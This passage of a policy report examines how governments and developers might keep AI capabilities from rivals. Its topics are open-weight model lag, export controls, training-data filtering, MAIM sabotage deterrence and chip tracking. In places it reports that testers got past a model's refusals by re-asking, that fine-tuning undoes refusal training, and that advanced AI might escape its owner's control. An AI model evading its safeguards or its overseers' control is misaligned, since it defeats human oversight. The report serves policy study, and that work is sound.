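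Publishing less is a milder form of secrecy. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public paper in 2017, and companies around the world, including in China, built on it. By April 2025, Google DeepMind was holding back some "strategic" papers for six months, according to the Financial Times. A delay of that length could preserve part of a lead when rivals are only months behind. But outside scientists can't check or improve the work in the meantime, and researchers who want academic careers may go elsewhere.

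Governments could also restrict who works at AI companies. US export rules already treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A broad ban on hiring Chinese researchers would be much more damaging than these rules. The think tank MacroPolo found that, in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States.

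Researchers who feel unwelcome may move to the rival country, taking far more knowledge with them than they could pass on in a conversation. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then sent him to China, where he led the missile programme. A more recent crackdown on espionage in universities, the Justice Department's China Initiative, ran from 2018 to 2022. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent around the end of that period, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Far fewer will probably leave, but even a small fraction of that group would include many capable scientists.

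Screening people for a few sensitive roles is easier to justify than a rule based on nationality. It might have caught Ding, who was negotiating with a Chinese company while he was copying Google's files. It can't stop an honest employee from taking a new job and remembering what worked at the old one.

### How far open-weight models trail

Developers also lawfully release weights, and researchers have tried to measure how long open-weight models take to match a capability after it first appears in a closed model. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests on one scale.

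For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 scored just below that in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November with 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margin of error for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Because a single model's lag is this uncertain, an average over several models is more reliable.

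*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured the lag on cyber skills alone. AISI's testers gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. They also let models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On each test, they matched each open model with the closed model whose results were most similar and counted the months between the two releases.

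| Source | What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

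The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the gap had widened since July. AISI's earlier measurements put the lag at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on AISI's tests.

All these figures describe the past. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what closed models could do in February. After February, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will repeat those jumps. In a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's later Kimi K3, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. K3 was far behind them but ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's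 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests can make open-weight models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside companies that keep no data, and those services may be badly configured.

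Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November 2026 some observers expected the lag to grow to nine months, and cites scarcer rented chips and stronger defences against distillation. It is too early to credit the November rental rule, because it had been in force for only days and existing operators had until February to comply.

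The open-weight models that AISI tested were also cheaper to use than the closed ones. The institute estimated that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

### Which government could stop publication

The United States has never restricted the publication of weights. In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than limit them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced the first export control written for weights, under the classification number 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries. The rule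 exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

The threshold was based on the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it marks as speculative, so the control might not have covered OpenAI's best model of that summer. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 and was trained with less than a tenth of that computation.

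BIS dropped the control in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It can still act against individual companies. In its June 2026 order to Anthropic, it treated an AI model as an item it could control, a claim Mayer Brown considers novel. Sending someone a model's weights would much more clearly be an export than giving them access to a hosted model. The White House has also set up a voluntary review of some closed frontier models for cyber risk, but the review reportedly excludes open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

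Even under a strict American law on publication, hostile actors could still get capable open-weight models, because many of the leading ones are Chinese. A Stanford analysis, described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, found that 63 per cent of the new adapted models on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. If American companies stopped publishing, users abroad would probably rely on Chinese models even more.

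China may restrict these exports itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the list would include the weights of models above certain thresholds, and the commerce ministry cited the risk of non-state actors using the technology to attack critical infrastructure. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten best models. Reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important" Chinese data. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size threshold.

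The draft is much looser for open-weight models than these thresholds suggest. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, from the state-run Global Times, explains that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. New open-source exports could receive automatic licences. This would let Beijing stop a particular release without ending open-source releases altogether. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must register covered exports immediately, while the ministries are still considering the draft, which no earlier revision of the list had required. The ministries took comments until 15 November, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

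### The choice before release

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them, so it has to weigh the benefits against the loss of control beforehand. AISI notes that users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Safety researchers also need access to weights for some of their work. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users, or improve that model's safeguards.

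A sensible first step is to find out what an attacker could do with the model's weights. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks. The result was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. Testing only the model's intended uses would not have shown how capable someone could make it after removing the safeguards.

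If the test results are worrying, the developer can delay the model's release. OpenAI, for instance, postponed gpt-oss for further safety work. The benefit depends on what other developers do. If someone else will publish an equally capable model in four months, holding one back for a year delays hostile users by only four months. Delay helps most when the model is well ahead of every other open-weight model, but that is also when the developer gains most from being first.

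Restricting access to approved researchers keeps more options open, provided that the weights stay on the developer's computers. A restriction does little once hundreds of people have the file, as Meta found when LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023. A developer can instead offer a closed service, or publish a smaller model and keep the largest to itself.

The remaining option is to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and anyone with the weights can undo the refusals with a little more training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

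A program first checked every document for terms common in research on dangerous pathogens, and most documents had too few to need further review. In one version of the filter, a small language model then judged the rest, so that a harmless medical article could stay in the training data. The filtering added less than one per cent to the computation needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data did little better than random guessing on questions about biological threats, with no measurable loss of general ability.

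The researchers then simulated an attacker who had downloaded the weights by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times longer than models protected only after their main training. An attacker would therefore need a good collection of dangerous text and the skill to use it, and someone with both would have less need for the model.

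The protection failed against a simpler method, in which the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models could use it, so a model that can search the web may recover much of what the filter removed. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor substitute for the problems someone would meet in a laboratory.

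Later work gives some reason to think that filtering will work on larger models. In January 2026 Rathi and Radford published tests in which they removed medical knowledge from models of various sizes by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size. In the largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation 7,000-fold would have. These models were still much smaller than a frontier model, and medicine was a stand-in for more dangerous subjects.

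Results from biology models are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that further training on sequences from 110 human viruses restored some of the missing ability. Those sequences are public, and they amount to far less data than attackers would need to restore a language model's knowledge.

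Filtering training data suits biology better than cyber security, because a model can be useful to most people without information on how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In cyber security, finding a flaw to repair it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, so a developer that removed this knowledge would also make its model worse at programming. Filtering is most useful against small groups that depend on models they can download, and does little against a rival state, which can supply the missing data or train its own model.

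## Threatening sanctions or sabotage

A government trying to keep its technology from a rival state can also threaten to sanction the companies that acquire it. Some strategists go further and propose threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

### What a threat needs

A government making a threat must be able to detect when the other side does what it was warned not to do. The threat must also meet Lonergan's conditions: the other side has to understand it, believe it, lose more by defying it than by complying, and have some assurance that complying will bring relief.

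*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, gives a longer checklist of seven conditions. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Two of the conditions are easy to overlook. The acquirer must have no way of getting what it wants without crossing the line, and it must respond to costs and benefits. The checklist leaves out assurance, although Pauly's work on nuclear bargaining suggests that threats often fail for lack of it.

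Suppose that copying American models is worth 10 units to a company and that sanctions would cost it 40. If it expects a 30 per cent chance of sanctions if it copies and none if it stops, its expected loss from copying is 12, which is more than the 10 it gains, so it stops. But it may expect a 20 per cent chance of sanctions even if it stops, perhaps because it thinks Washington wants to hold back every Chinese AI company. Stopping then reduces its expected loss by only 4, which is less than the 10 it would give up, so it goes on copying.

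### The warning to Chinese distillers

Scott Bessent's July 2026 warning covered only distillation that was covert, industrial in scale and serious enough to "cross the line into IP theft" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). Bessent did not say where that line was. The campaigns Anthropic had described differed greatly in size, and a company couldn't tell from the warning whether one as small as DeepSeek's counted as industrial.

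American providers can often detect a large campaign, but proving who ordered it is harder. The September advisory contains mistakes about dates, which an accused company can cite to claim that the government is guessing.

Being added to the Entity List would also hurt some of these companies much more than others. Z.AI, formerly called Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025. It has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models, and American agencies still accuse it of distillation. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in many countries, would have more to lose. The Treasury can impose harsher sanctions that freeze a company's American assets and cut it off from payments in dollars, but those would also hurt the company's American partners.

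The warning was weak mainly because the government seemed unwilling to act on it. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June a panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Five weeks later, Bessent threatened DeepSeek and others with the same penalty. By early December the government had apparently not listed or sanctioned any company for distillation.

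The warning may still have had an effect. The campaigns for which the agencies gave the clearest dates took place before July, and a company that stopped would have no reason to announce it.

Meanwhile, Washington was offering some of the same companies a benefit without asking for restraint in return. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Nvidia said in November that it had shipped only limited numbers and had stopped. Still, the prospect of losing 75,000 chips might have given Alibaba a strong incentive not to distill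 Claude, but there is no sign that BIS made the approval conditional on this.

American and Chinese officials also held talks in Chengdu in July. China was willing that month to act against distillation that amounted to theft, so the two governments had a chance to agree on what counts as theft. An agreed definition would have made Bessent's threat clearer and given Beijing a reason to enforce it itself. Neither of the summits that followed produced one.

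### What China can threaten in return

China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. In late September 2025 the United States issued the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, and in October China announced broad controls on rare-earth exports. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and both sides backed down for a year. China suspended its new controls, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and port fees on Chinese ships, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*.

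China's threat met the conditions much better than Bessent's later threat did. Washington knew which measures Beijing objected to, and Beijing could easily see whether they were in force. A shortage of rare earths would hurt American factories, and China had already shown that it would act. It also eased its controls when the United States made concessions. But the deal also covered tariffs and fentanyl, so the rare-earth controls may not explain every American concession.

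The United States had also bargained with chip controls earlier that year. When it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule now expires on the same day as the extended trade truce, 10 January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Each concession may have been worth making, but together they give Beijing reason to think American controls are negotiable, which weakens the next threat.

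China's leverage has limits. It did not prevent the US Commerce Department from issuing the November rule on rented computing power three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters the same day that he did not want to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

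Carrying out that warning could hurt China too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing needed to hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. China could also let its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony resume, since the suspension was due to expire later in November. Both measures would encourage other countries to open their own mines and refineries, much as chip bans encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

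The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no agreement on chips or distillation. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but that this had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

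Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The two governments also agreed to a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials could use these meetings to explain privately what they would punish and what would end the punishment. They have less to offer as a reward for restraint. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead.

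### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues developed the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to address a much larger danger than copied answers. They consider what great powers would do if a rival came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that no other state could resist, and its rivals could not rely on its promises to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. If every great power expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance.

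The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, whereas a state that carries out a MAIM attack acts first.

The attacks would escalate in steps. A state could start by covertly interfering with a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres. If these attacks failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate, to build data centres away from cities, and to develop ways of inspecting one another's projects.

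The clearest red line they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Thousands of copies of a model might design a better one, which would then design its own successor. Hendrycks has said this would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and interfere.

### Whether a rival could see the line and enforce it

Abecassis objects that this line comes too late. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, the project may be very close to the advantage its rivals fear, which leaves the rivals little time to respond and no room for error. AI systems will probably also take over research gradually. If they do 60 per cent of it this year and 70 per cent next year, there is no point at which the rivals clearly have to act.

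If a government drew the line at an earlier stage by banning one capability, it would have to restrict many useful ones too, because a model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also good at AI research. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will do, and a foreign spy would know even less. Developers also often make a model more capable after its main training by adding tools.

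Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would help reveal violations. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state must be able to see violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. It could threaten other targets to gain access for inspectors, but he thinks states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states will struggle to observe a rival's progress in AI. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power, but better algorithms also drive progress and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model took American officials by surprise in January 2025. A breakthrough might happen too quickly for analysts to detect, and research is hard to monitor when it is spread over many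 laboratories. Spying is also risky, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may steal the methods for building it.

Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI program. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack needlessly. Or it might miss an important new design and do nothing. If both governments fear acting too late, each may attack early because it expects the other to do the same.

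In Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the comparison with nuclear deterrence has seven parts:

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | The situation with AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | No single advance clearly calls for a response |
| The victim can see missiles coming | Developers may conceal a project, and outsiders may misjudge its capabilities |
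| The victim knows who attacked | Attacks using AI could be hard to trace |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows what would survive an attack using advanced AI |
| Striking back almost certainly succeeds | A developer can rebuild a data centre or train elsewhere |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape its owner's control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Governments have not yet adopted the idea |

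They also doubt that governments would be willing to carry out the threat. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war against the risk that the project would make the United States dominant, and might well prefer to wait.

### Whether sabotage can do more than delay

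Abecassis doubts that a rival who saw a violation could stop the project by sabotaging it. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model as they go, so if someone corrupts it they can return to an earlier copy. A cyberattack on the hardware would probably miss much of it. He notes that Stuxnet seems to have affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread over different sites with different owners. In war games he has watched, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but never halted them.

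A delay might not deter a government that thinks world dominance is at stake. To make the penalty large enough, its rival would have to threaten targets beyond the project. That threat would rely on punishment instead of denial and would be more likely to start a war.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that a state loses essentially as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). Suppose a project is worth 100 units and an attack has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. If the state stops, it gets nothing, whereas it can expect 20 units from continuing, less whatever it spends in the meantime. It therefore has no reason to stop unless that spending exceeds 20 units or the attack does other damage.

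Rehman and colleagues also describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", and worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Some of these researchers have since proposed alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and assurance over threats of preventive war.

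A state that expects to be dominated may attack first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think this is most likely if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage. Such a promise would be especially hard to enforce because the state that made it would have become much stronger. A treaty that depends on outside pressure would be weakest once that state could withstand the pressure.

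### The defence of ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still influence behaviour. Governments could begin with a rough line and make it clearer through regular talks.

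If those talks fail, early escalation, such as a small cyberattack, can show the developer's government that its rival objects to a particular activity and may go further. That government can then stop the activity, negotiate or prepare for a more serious attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is useful even against a state that continues, because that state has to spend money protecting its project and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

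They also think that the comparison with nuclear deterrence misleads critics. A saboteur doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, because it is not retaliating. The victim also doesn't need to know who attacked, since the prospect of losing the project could deter it anyway. Many of the dangers the critics describe, such as mistaken attacks, would exist in any race for superintelligence, even if no one had proposed MAIM.

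The last of these points is persuasive, but the power grid example is much weaker, because Russia and China may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Small attacks can also be misread. If the developer thinks a damaged server is an accident, it won't learn what its rival will not tolerate, and if it sees the damage as the start of a war, it may respond far more strongly than the rival expected.

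Oscar Delaney has put numbers on his own judgement. In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the estimate depends on three claims:

- He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months.
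- If that happened, he gives another 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. The result is sensitive to small changes, rising to 39 per cent if each number is ten percentage points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower. It is one researcher's considered guess, and there are no past cases to check it against.

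### Sabotage against slow acquisition

Delaney's estimate is for a Chinese attack on a leading American project. A government trying to keep its AI from a hostile actor is in nearly the opposite position, because it is usually ahead and the hostile actor is catching up. Catching up also doesn't give the hostile actor the overwhelming advantage that would justify an attack under MAIM.

The Malaysian case shows why threatening sabotage is poorly suited to preventing gradual transfers. To stop the Chinese company from training its model, the United States would have had to attack a data centre in a friendly country that other customers might also have been using. No American government would do that over 300 servers, and the company would know it. Once the engineers had taken the model home, attacking the data centre would have achieved nothing.

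Most of the other channels offer no better target. A set of copied answers fits on a small drive, and a thief can keep model weights in several places. Large clusters of chips are easier to hit, but an acquirer can build one gradually from smuggled, domestic and legally bought chips without giving a rival enough reason to bomb it. MAIM might still deter the acquirer from using that cluster for an intelligence recursion. But by then the acquirer would already have the cluster and any lesser capabilities it wanted, such as a model that finds software flaws.

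Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both, so this line suits slow acquisition better than a line based on what a model can do. But he proposes it as a way to stop advanced AI development altogether. The United States has more large clusters than China, so it would have to limit itself too. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a line that applied only to Chinese clusters.

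A government could still use covert sabotage to slow an acquirer without trying to deter it. It might interfere with smuggled servers before delivery or corrupt a training run. This resembles the hassling that Schram studied and carries the same risk that the acquirer adapts. The acquirer might also retaliate by sabotaging less well protected American companies.

MAIM also conflicts with efforts to keep model weights secret. It is most stable when each side can see and damage the other's projects, so Delaney's list of policies that would support it includes not pursuing the highest security level. Weaker security would also let a foreign intelligence service steal the model. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article describes stealing weights as arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states. Some transfer could therefore be stabilising for a government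 that mainly fears a rival's sudden dominance, but a government that fears criminals and terrorists would have to worry about another place from which the weights could leak.

### Criminals, terrorists and those who shelter them

Threats work least well against small groups. Five people running a downloaded model on one server may be unknown to any government until they act, and a government can't warn people it doesn't know about. The group also has little that a state could take before they act. Seizing a rented server would cost them a few thousand dollars, and they could load the same model onto another one.

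Hendrycks and colleagues leave terrorists out of MAIM because it depends on rational opponents, although many terrorists do weigh costs and benefits. Some want a violent response because it might win them recruits, so a threat of retaliation may encourage them. Others are willing to die. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND argued in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (2002) that governments should look at the different people a terrorist organisation relies on, because some are easier to influence than others. A financier with a house and a bank account or a biologist with a career has more to lose than a suicide bomber.

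Criminals want money and freedom, so they should be easier to deter if a government can identify and reach them. In December 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group that stole from bank accounts and extorted ransoms. The sanctions made it illegal for American victims to pay the group, which threatened its income. This hurt the group, but instead of giving up crime, its members repeatedly renamed their software, and some later used another gang's, so that victims would not know whom they were paying.

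A government can also put pressure on the state where a group operates, since that state has far more to lose than the group does. After ransomware attacks on American companies in 2021, President Biden pressed President Putin to act against gangs in Russia. In January 2022, Russia arrested 14 alleged members of the REvil gang at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation soon ended. The case shows that a host state can sometimes act when it wants to, but its willingness may depend on unrelated disputes.

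Some hosts refuse even under severe pressure. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 to make them hand over Osama bin Laden. They still had not done so two years later, when the United States invaded Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks. Other hosts would like to help but lack the police or technical staff, so threatening them achieves little unless someone also provides the means to comply.

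Holding a sponsor responsible requires evidence that it supplied the capability. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush said that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to terrorists. Investigators can compare recovered nuclear material with samples from known sources, though not always conclusively. They might also identify which AI model weights a group had used, but if those weights were public, anyone could have downloaded them. Even a distinctive copy of a stolen model wouldn't show who had passed it on.

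Governments can more reasonably hold a host responsible for things it can observe and control, such as large data centres, training camps, or suppliers that repeatedly ignore warnings. The November rule follows this approach by threatening import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. It would be much harder to hold China responsible for every crime committed with a Chinese open-weight model, and the same principle would make the United States responsible for crimes committed with models published by Meta and OpenAI.

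## Keeping a transferred capability revocable

A seller that wants to be able to take a capability back has to arrange this before handing it over, by making the buyer depend on something the seller keeps supplying, such as answers, a key or a licence. The seller can then cut off the supply without getting the buyer's consent or launching an attack. The table ranks six kinds of transfer from easiest to hardest to take back.

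| What the receiver gets | What revocation removes | What the receiver keeps | The mechanism in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | All further answers | Answers already collected and models trained on them | In use |
| Rented compute | All further computation | Models already trained | In use |
| Encrypted weights on its own machines | The use of the model, once the key expires | Past answers, and the whole model if it has broken the protection | In use, but weak against an owner who attacks the hardware |
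| Exported chips | Today, only updates and repairs; with an expiring licence, all further computation | Models already trained, and the chips as spare parts | Tracking in use for some chips; expiring licences only proposed |
| Downloadable weights | Updates and support | The whole model | None |
| Know-how | Further teaching and contact | Everything learned | None |

### Ending a customer's access

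In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would soon block their programs from using its models. Within days the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were offering free usage to anyone who switched to their models, and the block brought them new customers. Microsoft's cloud customers in China could still use OpenAI's models.

A provider of rented compute has somewhat more power, because it also holds the customer's files. If it closes the account during a training run, the customer loses the work done since it last copied the unfinished model elsewhere, which is at most a day's training if it makes a copy every night. When the data centre is in Malaysia, the American government can't close the account itself and has to pressure the operator to do it.

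### Locating a chip by signal delay

Before a seller can act against a diverted chip, it has to know that the chip is missing. TechSpot describes a method in which a server sends the chip messages and times its replies. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. Hainan, China's southernmost large island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds.

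A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make the signal travel faster. Slow networks also make chips seem further away, which causes false alarms, but inspectors can deal with most of these by repeating the test. The chip must also sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it, or an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Someone who extracted the key could still do this.

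The method works at the scale of countries. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool covered over 100,000 chips, which is fewer than CNAS's central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

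TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system estimates location from signal delay. The tool can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two latest generations, but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips in the Hao Global smuggling case.

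A smuggler can leave the tool off its servers, so the tool is most useful if someone compares its readings with a list of every chip sold and investigates the chips that don't report. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for ignoring it. Honest companies still have a reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive whose firm supplies customers in Malaysia said the firm would adopt the tool if that helped to get orders approved.

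### The Chip Security Act

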